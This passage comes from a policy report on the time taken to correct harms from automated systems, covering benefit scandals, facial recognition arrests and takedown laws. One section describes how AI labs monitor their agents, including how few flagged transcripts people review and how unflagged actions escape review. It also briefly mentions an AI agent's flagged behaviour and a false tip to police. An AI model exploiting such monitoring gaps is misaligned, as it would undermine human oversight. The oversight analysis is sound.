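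GPT-5-mini labelled one record of Holmen's case as including a restriction on the system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's decision to suspend its news summaries in the UK. Anyone counting labels would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT because of Holmen.

The studies also count unfinished cases as if they had no remedy. Suppose a database records 100 incidents a year for ten years, and victims in 10% of them eventually get compensation, always after four years. Only the 600 oldest incidents have had time to lead to compensation, so the database shows 60 payments in 1,000 incidents, or 6% instead of the true 10%. Xiao and colleagues note that few of the lawsuits in their data had ended, so their figure is probably somewhat too low for this reason. The problem is worse for Popchanovska and colleagues, who read only the first article linked to each incident and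 so would usually miss a settlement reached two years later.

### No date of correction

A survival curve would avoid this last problem, but it needs the date of each correction. None of the fields that Popchanovska and colleagues list for the three databases is a date of correction. AIAAIC records when an incident occurred and the responses to it, and the OECD's monitor records mitigation actions, but neither lists a date for the response. Popchanovska and colleagues leave the duration of harm and the time to recovery to future research.

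Allmendinger and colleagues found a start date for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. For the rest, they used the date under which the database listed the incident. Where they had both dates, the listing came a median of 117 days after the start, and more than 485 days after it for a quarter of the incidents.

Calculating a harm's duration from the date a database listed it would badly understate how long the person was affected. If a harm starts on 1 January, is listed on 28 April and ends on 8 May, the person lives with it for 127 days, but counting from the listing gives only ten.

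Researchers could recover some dates by hand from the linked articles, as in the timelines above, but mainly for famous cases. A reliable record would need the deployer or the victim to report when the harm ended.

### A stopwatch inside the laboratories

The nearest existing measure at AI laboratories comes from a proposal about risks inside the companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, warn that laboratories are handing their own research over to AI agents. Automated monitors watch the agents and flag suspicious activity, and people review a tiny fraction of it. The report proposes that companies disclose their "time-to-review-and-patch", which is the sum of three intervals:

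1. from the agent's action to the monitor's flag
2. from the flag to a person's review
3. from the review to a fix that adequately limits the problem

In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Someone stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. This last step took 89% of the total 2 hours and 48 minutes, so a company that published only its time to detection would leave out most of the delay.

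The report also explains how the measure could serve as a warning. People at Anthropic review about 50 flagged transcripts a week, so if an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at that pace would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could work faster in an emergency, but doubt that it could speed up enough in a severe one. They want the US government's AI standards centre to turn this and other measures into a reporting standard, since companies now publish such times only occasionally and in their own ways.

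Time-to-review-and-patch is counted from the agent's action rather than from a complaint, which is the right starting point for a harm like the Philadelphia tip. But it misses some harms to individuals, because an action that no monitor flags has no review time, however long its effects last. The report therefore pairs the measure with a test in which companies plant flaws and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, much as researchers planted pictures on X.

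The measure also ends once the company has fixed the problem on its own side. Stopping a run contains the problem, but someone still has to tell the police that a tip was false. A fourth interval, from the fix to the correction for anyone the agent affected outside the company, would cover most of what time to remediation requires. Providers could record it whenever they know who was affected, as Anthropic knew once it had found the tip.

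## What inquiries into automated decisions found

Incident databases record when a harm became news but not when it ended. Royal commissions, auditors and courts are better sources on how long correction took, because they can demand a government's files and their cases run for years. In the cases below, the deployer is a public body. Inquiries took up these cases because the harm was severe, so the cases show how long correction can take, not how long it usually takes.

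The fullest records cover three benefit systems, two of which used no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged a person's yearly income across the fortnights in a year. Michigan's MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' records and applied fixed rules. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. But many of the worst cases began with suspicion of a childminding agency, and staff caused most of the harm by applying a harsh repayment rule.

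### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services started the scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported with tax office data, using a method called income averaging. If a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June, averaging would spread her earnings over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, or A$1,000 each. The system would then treat her as having hidden income in every fortnight for which she claimed, although she had earned nothing in any of them.

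Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The Federal Court ruled against it in November 2019, and in May 2020 the government promised refunds. By then it had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000. The higher figure probably includes people who received a false debt notice but had not paid.

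A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. Only A$112 million was compensation, or about A$290 each if split equally among 381,000 people. Lawyers successfully appealed because the settlement did not account for what a later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, had uncovered. On 23 June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each.

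Robodebt victims are due to receive their compensation before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Someone who received a false debt notice in late 2016 will have waited ten years. Parliament also had to pass a law to stop the payments from counting as income and reducing victims' other benefits. The bill took eight days to pass, from 10 to 17 September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

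The investigations of politicians and officials that the commission recommended ended in 2026, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. But the company that financed the class action has appealed over its share of the payout, Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state paid childcare benefit in advance. If officials found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they could reclaim the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Many officials also treated the parents as fraudsters. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote an internal memo concluding that the agency had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents. Her superiors didn't act on it. The country's highest administrative court dropped its strict reading of the repayment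 rule in October 2019, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the recovery, and she signs its progress reports. One of them, Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), shows how the recovery stood at the end of 2025:

- 69,577 parents had applied for compensation.
- The recovery agency had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and paid at least €30,000 to 43,301.
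- About 14,740 of the recognised victims had failed the first, quick check and passed only the full assessment.
- 8,703 objections were still open.

A third of the recognised victims therefore got a wrong or premature "not established" result the first time. If the recovery operation had stopped at the quick check, it would have finished a year earlier, at the end of 2024, but would have left them out.

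The same report gives the number of applications and finished assessments on 17 dates, which is enough to estimate the average wait with the counting method from the section on duration. The backlog was about 29,700 parents in April 2021, peaked at about 44,200 that December and fell to about 360 by the end of 2025. If it changed steadily between the published dates, the parents waited a total of 49 million days, an average of about 23 months for each of the 69,577 parents, not counting any time before April 2021. This is the wait for the full assessment, and many parents had already received €30,000 after the quick check.

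The Dutch scheme also pays victims €500 for every half-year between the first bad news about the benefit and the final assessment, so ten years adds €10,000. But the minimum payment is €30,000, and 61% of the victims assessed got no more than that. For most of them, the length of the harm probably made no difference to the payment.

The next step is compensation for losses that the standard payment doesn't cover, such as a home, a job or a parent's health. Only 3,348 parents had received it by the end of 2025. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), a letter to parliament, puts the expected total at 26,000 claims and states that the original route would have taken another ten to twenty years to clear them. The government opened faster routes and aims to finish by the end of 2027.

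The Dutch benefits recovery operation will probably miss that target. The most popular route, a foundation called SGH, closes about 300 claims a month and needs to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At its current rate, SGH would need about two years to close the 7,250 claims it had in July 2026. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, by the member of parliament Moinat (2026), cites a newspaper report that parents wait 180 days before SGH starts on their claim. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that each year of delay costs the state about €200 million.

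Some harms are taking longer to correct. The authorities took some victims' children into care, and the government had promised to review all of those files but is not doing so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). One couple had only recently got both their daughters, aged 12 and 13, back from foster care.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. When the software found a mismatch between a claim and an employer's records, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. Many claimants had found work and no longer looked at the account. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone reading the file. The system also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt later did with a year's earnings. The penalty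 was four times the supposed overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. It then reviewed 22,427 of those findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Including cases in which staff were involved, the state had falsely accused about 40,000 people. By August 2017 it had finished its review and returned about $21 million.

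Compensation took much longer. A second lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in September 2015. The state argued that the claimants had sued too late and that Michigan's constitution gave them no right to damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022. The parties then settled for $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. This ended the main case, so little is formally open in 2026. But the settlement covered only people whose money the state had seized, so people the agency had labeled as frauds but never collected from received no share.

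### Which step took longest

The three cases allow a comparison of stages that companies usually merge into one figure:

| Stage | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Late 2014 | March 2017 | April 2015 at the latest |
| Practice stopped | November 2019 | October 2019 | August 2015 |
| Victims identified | May 2020 | End of 2025, among those who applied | August 2017 |
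| Final compensation | Due by the end of 2026 | About 16,000 parents still waiting | Approved in January 2024 |
| From warning to stop | 5 years | 2.5 years | 4 months |
| From stop to identification | 6 months | 6 years | 2 years |
| From stop to final compensation | 7 years | More than 7 years | More than 8 years |

In every case, compensating the people harmed took longer than any other step. Michigan stopped its system far sooner than Australia did, but its victims waited longer after the shutdown to be compensated. A regulator who tracked only when deployers switched off faulty systems would have ranked Michigan best by a wide margin.

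The time taken to identify victims varied most, partly because of the software. Robodebt applied one formula, so the government could search its records for debts that relied on income averaging. In the Dutch case, many officials had made many kinds of mistake, so the recovery agency had to go through each parent's history year by year. Fully automated errors may be easier to trace than human ones if the deployer keeps its logs.

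These dates don't apply directly to companies. Public bodies can't go out of business to escape a claim, and parliaments and courts can force them to reopen old files. A private deployer might correct a decision faster because it doesn't need a new law to pay someone. It might also stop at a refund when it owed more, because no inquiry examined the case.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

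Facial recognition does use machine learning. It compares a face from, say, a shop's security camera with a database of photos and returns the most similar ones. US police forces describe a match as a lead and not as proof, but several have arrested the wrong person on little else. Four cases show how far the harm to one person can vary:

| Person | Arrest | Time in custody | Charges dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
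| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | February 2019 | About 10 days | After about 9 months |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | January 2020 | 30 hours | After 2 weeks |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | February 2023 | 11 hours | Within a month |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee | July 2025 | More than 5 months | After more than 5 months |

The evidence that cleared wrongly accused people was often easy to get. Lipps was in jail over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, but her bank records showed she was in Tennessee when it happened. She had lost her home and her car by the time prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve 2025.

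Williams was cleared in two weeks, but the practice that had led to his arrest stayed largely in place, and Detroit police later arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. Williams settled with the city in June 2024, almost four and a half years after his arrest. He received $300,000, and the city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone and that it would review cases back to 2017.

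The Washington Post counted at least eight known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by January 2025. Lipps and Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, bring the number to at least ten. The true total is probably higher, because police don't always tell defendants that software identified them. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge, or whose case ends quietly, may never learn of the match.

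### What prolonged the harm

All three benefit agencies made people prove their innocence. Under Robodebt, the government asked welfare recipients to find old payslips to disprove an estimate it had no legal basis to make. The Royal Commission's report called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", according to Information Age. MiDAS treated people who did not respond as guilty. In the Dutch recovery, parents who choose an individual calculation of their losses bear the burden of proof again. They must show that the benefits scandal caused the losses and how large they were, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. The faster routes use standard amounts and require less proof.

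Missing records slowed the Dutch recovery. The state can't always tell whether it wrote to parents before it stopped their benefit, or whether they replied. The newspaper NRC claimed in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, partly because of these gaps. The state secretary calls that account incorrect and argues that the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out. She also refuses to reassess anyone, because that would mean repeating every full assessment. Because the records are incomplete, settling the dispute would cause another long delay.

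Sharing files is also slow. Parents who object to a decision need their case file, and staff have to black out other people's details first. They prepared 13,547 files this way in 2025.

False debts caused people problems with organisations that the agency didn't control. Robodebt victims told the Royal Commission that they were afraid when debt collectors contacted them. Dutch families that repaid false debts often fell behind on rent, loans or taxes. The Dutch recovery operation has since cancelled about €1.06 billion of debts to public bodies and paid €215.8 million of arrears to private creditors. Reversing the original decisions alone would not have cleared these debts.

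Officials were also reluctant to admit error. The New Daily reports that the Robodebt inquiry heard evidence of bureaucrats ignoring advice that the scheme might be unlawful. The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about that advice in 2017, more than two years before the scheme stopped. The Prime Minister of Australia blames ministers of the previous government for dismissing warnings for almost five years. This is a rival party's view, but it fits the dates. In the Netherlands, Palmen's memo did not become public until 2020.

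A simpler cause is that the agencies didn't know how long correction was taking. The Dutch administrative court decided two cases on 2 December 2026 in which it had asked the benefits agency how long a claim for further losses generally takes. The agency couldn't say, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). About 16,000 parents were waiting, and the agency had been working on only 2,770 claims in mid-August. Without an estimate, the court felt bound to apply a two-week legal deadline that it knew was unrealistic.

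The state does not cause all of the delay. Parents who use the ministry's own online desk can expect an offer after about a month, while the foundation SGH takes three times as long and often has a queue. Four out of five still choose SGH, where they can tell their story and have their damages calculated from it. Another thousand have registered with SGH and taken no further step. Some may be too exhausted to continue, and others may not trust the state enough to deal with it directly. A deployer's records should separate time victims chose to take from time they spent waiting for the deployer.

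## What happens when the law sets a deadline

The Dutch court's two-week deadline did little for the waiting parents because the benefits agency had no way to meet it. A legal deadline helps a harmed person only if the organisation can meet it and someone enforces it. Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a request from the person shown.

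### How the Take It Down Act works

The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request. According to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request contains:

- the signature of the person shown, or of someone they have authorised
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual
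- contact details

An identity document isn't on the list, although X's nudity form demanded one in 2024. The second item can be hard to provide. Indicator notes that many fake nudes circulate in private groups and disappearing messages that victims can't open. A girl who hears from classmates that a picture of her exists may have no link to send, and without one the deadline doesn't start to run. Some sites also require an account, and Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, notes that creating one can mean handing over more personal data if the site checks ages.

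A platform must act on a valid request as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest, according to the National Law Review. The duty covers real and AI-made images. It applies to services that mainly host what users post, such as social media, messaging apps and games, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual images. Internet providers, email services and sites that mostly publish their own material are exempt.

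The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies within the same 48 hours. The FTC tells businesses that victims don't have to report each copy. This requirement would have helped on X in 2024, when researchers reported one copy of a picture and X left an identical one online.

Orrick notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unsettled. Platforms usually find copies by comparing digital fingerprints called hashes. The simplest hashes match only exact copies of a file, while "perceptual" hashes can also match cropped or resized copies. Neither kind reliably detects a new fake of the same person, and an AI tool can make dozens in an afternoon, so the victim would have to report each one separately.

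The FTC recommends but does not require that platforms also use hashes to stop a removed image from coming back, and share the hashes with services such as StopNCII.org so that other platforms can block it. A platform that does only what the Act requires brings a case to Contained and some way towards Cleared on the five-level scale from an earlier section.

A platform that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Under the general law that governs the FTC, each day of a continuing failure to comply with a rule counts as a separate violation. If the FTC applied that clause to a picture that stayed up for 30 days past the deadline, the maximum penalty would be about $1.6 million. Victims can complain to the FTC, but the Act gives them no right to sue the platform.

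### Enforcement so far

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, X, Reddit and Discord, to remind them of it. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report a platform that ignored a valid request or offers no way to make one.

A day later the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. It believed that these sites had no process for removal requests. The FTC wrote that the letters were not a formal finding of a violation and asked each company to get in touch within 48 hours.

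Since then, the FTC's visible work has mostly been informing the public. In September, FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to file a complaint if 48 hours had passed without removal or a reply. FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) announced a December event for librarians, since people go to them for help. The agency does not appear to have published a count of complaints or announced a penalty against any platform for missing the 48-hour deadline.

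The FTC may lack the staff to enforce the deepfake takedown law. Its chief, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that the agency would need people to process complaints and systems to track platforms that don't comply. Biometric Update's *FTC chief warns deepfake takedown law requires urgent infrastructure overhaul* reports that the subcommittee's chair agreed that a flat budget of $425.7 million would not cover rising costs.

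Prosecutors have moved faster under a different part of the Act, which makes publishing such images a crime. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the law, describes the seizure of two websites that distributed sexual deepfakes. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler, the first person convicted under the Act, pleaded guilty in April and received 15 years in prison for a wider campaign of images and threats. Prosecutions may deter others, but they don't show how quickly any platform removed a picture.

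It is uncertain how far the Act applies to AI companies. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) argues that the Act's definition of a platform leaves unclear what it requires of companies that build image generators but host no user content. The FTC's warnings suggest that the agency will treat some of these companies as covered. But if a boy makes a fake nude on such a site and sends it to others by phone, the site may have no copy to remove.

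### Other countries' deadlines

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Valid request from the person shown | 48 hours | Platform duty in force since May 2026 |
| German Network Enforcement Act | User's complaint | 24 hours if obviously illegal, usually 7 days otherwise | Ended in May 2024 |
| French online hate law | User's notice | 24 hours | Never took effect |
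| EU Digital Services Act | Knowledge of the illegal content | "Expeditiously" | In force |
| EU terrorist content regulation | Order from a national authority | 1 hour | In force since June 2022 |
| Indian IT rules, for intimate images | Complaint by or for the person shown | 2 hours, previously 24 | Amended in February 2026 |
| British Online Safety Act | Notice or other knowledge | "Swiftly" | In force, with a 48-hour rule for intimate images planned |

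Germany has the longest record. From January 2018, its Network Enforcement Act applied in full to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country and carried fines of up to €50 million. Networks that received many complaints also had to publish reports about the complaints.

In the first half of 2018, YouTube counted about 215,000 reported items and removed 27% of them, and Twitter counted about 265,000 and removed 11%. Both reported making more than nine in ten of these removals within 24 hours. Facebook counted only 1,704 reported items, removed 21%, and made about three quarters of those removals within 24 hours.

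Facebook's total was tiny because it had put its form for the German law where few people found it and left out complaints made through its ordinary reporting button. In 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for incomplete reporting. Snapchat's 63-hour median also appears to cover only people who found the legal form. When a deadline applies to only one complaint channel, a company has a reason to make that channel hard to find.

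In May 2020 the French parliament passed a stricter law, which gave platforms 24 hours after a user's notice to remove obviously illegal hate speech and some sexual content, with fines of up to €1.25 million. In June the Constitutional Council struck down the 24-hour rule before it took effect. It objected that platforms alone had to judge what was illegal, without a court, within a very short time, and that they faced a penalty from the first failure. In the Council's view, this could only encourage platforms to remove lawful posts as well.

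The EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content avoids part of that objection, because a national authority has already judged the material when it orders the removal, and the platform can challenge the order in court. For other illegal content, the EU sets no deadline in hours. A host keeps its protection from liability if it acts "expeditiously" once it knows about the content.

As of June 2026, Harlan and colleagues described an amendment to Britain's Crime and Policing Bill that would match the American 48-hour deadline. India's two-hour deadline is now the shortest in the table for victims of sexual images. Two hours is long enough for a reviewer to check whether a picture is sexual, but leaves almost no time to question the person who posted it.

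### Correcting personal data

These removal laws don't cover most false statements that a chatbot makes about a private person. In the EU, the main deadline for those statements comes from the GDPR, which gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected "without undue delay". The company has one month to reply, with a possible extension of two more, the same as for an erasure request.

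Two lesser-known parts of the GDPR resemble stages of remediation in this report. One provides containment by letting a person demand that a company stop using disputed data while it checks whether they are accurate. The other deals with copies by requiring the company, after a correction, to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

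A reply can meet the one-month deadline without correcting anything, as OpenAI's reply about the wrong date of birth did. The person can then complain to the national authority, which has no deadline for deciding. If the authority gives them no news for three months, they can go to court.

American credit law handles unresolved disputes better. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau generally has 30 days to verify a disputed entry or delete it, so delay counts against the company. A similar rule for automated decisions would require an agency to clear a fraud flag it couldn't justify within a month. The hypothetical tenant in an earlier section, who waited 146 days, would then have had a clean record before her eviction.

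### Duties to report an incident

The AI incident laws from the first section time the notice to a government body, and so does New York's new law:

| Law | Deadline | Who gets the notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents | Market surveillance authority |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State emergency office, or an appropriate authority in an emergency |
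| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State |
| GDPR, for data breaches | 72 hours | Data protection authority |

New York's deadline is a fifth of California's ordinary one, but neither speeds up correction for a person harmed by a model. If the tenant's false fraud flag counted as a serious incident under the AI Act, the provider could meet its deadline by reporting it on day 15 and still leave her waiting another 131 days. The Act requires the provider to investigate afterwards and take corrective action, but that action concerns the risk from the system, not her benefit.

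The GDPR comes closest to joining the two duties. If a data breach is likely to put people at high risk, the company must also tell them without undue delay and describe what they can do to protect themselves. The AI laws in the table have no general equivalent. Such a duty would matter in cases like Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Reporting deadlines still help measure time to remediation because they create an official record of when the company knew about the harm, and a regulator can count from that date.

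### Do deadlines make companies faster?

The German figures suggest that large platforms can act within a day when the law requires it. They don't show how much difference the law made, because nobody counted the same complaints in the same way before 2018.

More years of data are available for voluntary deadlines. Under the EU's code on hate speech, the companies reviewed 40% of notices within 24 hours in 2016 and 90% in 2020, but only 64% in 2022. The rise came while governments were threatening to legislate, which may partly explain it. The fall is a reason to doubt that companies will keep meeting voluntary deadlines without penalties.

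The penalty may matter more than the number of hours allowed. In the 2024 test on X, only the copyright notices worked, although US copyright law sets no deadline in hours. It requires platforms to act "expeditiously", and a platform that doesn't can lose its protection against very large damages claims.

Evidence on the Take It Down Act itself is still missing. Repeating the X test would provide some. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, asks platforms to publish figures that would also help, including the number of requests, the average time to removal, and how many separate people the requests concerned. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish these figures, and Pfefferkorn expects them to publish the average only if it is under 48 hours.

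Even perfect compliance would have a limited effect on content that spreads quickly, because most of its engagement comes in the first 48 hours. The deadline does far more for someone like Elliston Berry, whose pictures stayed up for months.

### Three forums after the law passed

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) has been cited as a sign that the Act failed, but it needs careful reading. The study covers what happened after two events in the spring of 2025. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider dropped it.

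The paper also covers weekly post counts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other sites. Two are large pornographic forums that the paper does not name, and the third is a 4chan board where people ask strangers for sexual images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on that board, 86% asked for a fake of someone, mostly private people such as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

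To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used a method called synthetic control:

1. Take the site's other pornographic sections, which the events should not have affected.
2. Find the weighted mix of those sections whose weekly posts best match the deepfake section's before 28 April. It might be 60% of one section and 40% of another.
3. Use the same mix to predict the deepfake section's posts after that date.
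4. Subtract the prediction from the real number. If the mix predicts 1,000 posts in a week and users made 1,700, the estimated effect is 700.
5. Repeat the exercise for each unaffected section, as if the events had hit that one. The result is convincing only if the deepfake section strays from its prediction more than the others do.

| Section | Weekly change against prediction | Probability of so extreme a result by chance |
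|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 posts | 4% |
| Site A, deepfakes | +111 newly active contributors | 4% |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 posts | 2% |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +11 newly active contributors | 2% |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 posts | 54% |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 posts | 17% |
| 4chan request board | +3,294 posts | 10% |

Sharing of deepfakes rose in most of these sections and did not clearly fall in any. The 4chan result is weaker than it looks, because the comparison used only ten boards and so could not give a probability below 10%. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April.

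Whether the two events caused the increase is harder to establish. On Site A, posts began to exceed the predicted number in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around the time of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis from that date and got almost the same gap, which shows that the rise was real but doesn't identify its cause. Image generators were also improving throughout 2025, which would increase posts in a section for AI fakes but not in the other sections. With this method, that difference would be counted as an effect of the law.

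They favour the explanation that users moved over from MrDeepfakes, and that probably accounts for part of the rise. But MrDeepfakes had some 49,000 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and the weekly increase on Site A alone was more than five times that. Most of the growth therefore came from elsewhere, unless MrDeepfakes was much busier near its end or its posts each contained more than those on Site A.

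The study tests whether an upcoming criminal law and the loss of one big site deterred people from sharing deepfakes, and on these three sites they did not. It does not test the 48-hour rule, because its data end on 30 September 2025, almost eight months before the Act required platforms to remove anything.

A removal deadline affects how long each harm lasts, while the study measured new posts. If sharing rose by half but each picture stayed up for a fifth as long, the person-hours of harm would fall by 70% (1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3). Forums like these might not comply, however. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that any of the three was taking deepfakes down.

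### Wrongful removals

The main objection to short deadlines is that platforms will delete lawful posts to be safe. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the Act creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. The law firm Finnegan explains that a platform risks a fine if it keeps a genuine nonconsensual image but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith.

A hypothetical example shows how lopsided the incentives are. Suppose a post earns the platform 10 cents, and the FTC fines the platform about $53,000 for one in every thousand genuine removal requests it doesn't act on. The expected fine for leaving up a post after a genuine request is then about $53, so the platform saves money by removing the post whenever the chance that the request is genuine is above about one in 500. Checking requests also costs money, so the cheapest policy is to delete everything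 on request.

The Take It Down Act also requires no appeal and sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith, while US copyright law has both safeguards. Under copyright law, someone whose post is removed after a notice can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the post after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. A person who knowingly makes a false claim can owe damages.

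Pfefferkorn fears most for trans people, for sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and for political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself. The criticism comes from victims' advocates as well as free-speech groups. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, considers the removal process "highly susceptible to abuse".

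Copyright offers the largest sample of removal requests. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from 108 million of them. About 4% targeted material that didn't match the work it supposedly infringed, and another 28% raised questions about their validity. These figures measure flawed requests, not wrongful removals. Most of the requests came from automated systems working for rights holders, whereas a person reporting a nude picture of herself usually knows whether she agreed to it.

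By contrast, Germany's 24-hour limit did not frighten platforms into deleting whatever users reported, since YouTube and Twitter rejected 73% and 89% of it. But Germany fined companies for systematic failures, not single posts, so platforms faced less pressure on each decision than under the American law. The figures also can't show how many of the removed posts were lawful.

Nobody has comparable numbers for the Take It Down Act. The most useful figure would be the share of removals that platforms later reversed, though a platform that doesn't allow appeals would report zero even if some of its removals were mistaken.

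### Acting fast without deleting too much

One reply to the objection is that the law should cover only narrow categories, such as sexual images posted without consent. The French law gave platforms a day to recognise illegal hate speech, which can take courts months. A reviewer can tell in seconds whether a picture is sexual, but not always whether the woman consented, since a stolen photo can look exactly like one she posted herself. A narrow law therefore protects political argument fairly well but sex workers rather badly, because platforms may remove pictures they chose to post.

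Another approach is to hide the image at once and decide afterwards. Harlan and colleagues compared seven services, including Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and Google Search, and found that most keep a reported image visible instead of presuming it should come down. They also criticise designs that hide the image only from the person who reported it.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests, 900 genuine and 100 false, and its reviewers need 48 hours to reach the right answer:

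| Policy | Hours that genuine images stay visible | Effect on the 100 lawful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once without review | 0 | Gone for good |
| Leave up during the review | 43,200 | None |
| Hide at once, then review | 0 | Hidden for 48 hours each |

Hiding first looks clearly best here only because the reviewers make no mistakes. If they got 5% of cases wrong, they would delete five lawful posts and put 45 genuine images back online. Hiding first also lets anyone take down a post for two days by filing a false request, which could cost a performer most of the income from a new video. A platform could limit this by not automatically hiding posts reported by people who have filed false requests before.

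People need a quick appeal both when a platform leaves up an unlawful picture and when it removes a lawful one. Under the Act, a platform has 48 hours to take a picture down but no deadline for putting a lawful one back. In the EU, users can take a dispute to an outside body, but one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, needs 65 days on average. Requiring platforms to review an appeal from the person who posted the picture within the same 48 hours would take some reviewers' time, and it would make deleting every reported picture less attractive.

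## How a regulator could audit response times

Platforms don't have to publish how quickly they act on Take It Down requests, so the FTC is likely to hear about a missed deadline only if a victim complains. No regulator appears to audit how quickly AI deployers correct harms to individuals, so the audit described here is a proposal. It borrows from the EU's yearly audits of large platforms, researchers' test reports, and regulators' checks on repairs and complaints in other industries.

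### An audit in six steps

1. Define the clocks. The regulator decides which events start and stop each one, so that every deployer times the same thing. One clock runs from the start of the harm and another from the first notice. Both record the time to containment and the time to repair.
2. Require a fixed set of dates for every case. Nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.
3. Draw a sample from the raw logs. The auditor picks cases at random from all the notices that arrived in a given month, including those the deployer rejected or never answered.
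4. File test reports. Inspectors plant material, report it as a victim would, and time the response.
5. Contact complainants a few weeks after the recorded correction and ask whether it held.
6. Compare the logs with complaints that people made elsewhere, for example to a helpline, a dispute body or the police.

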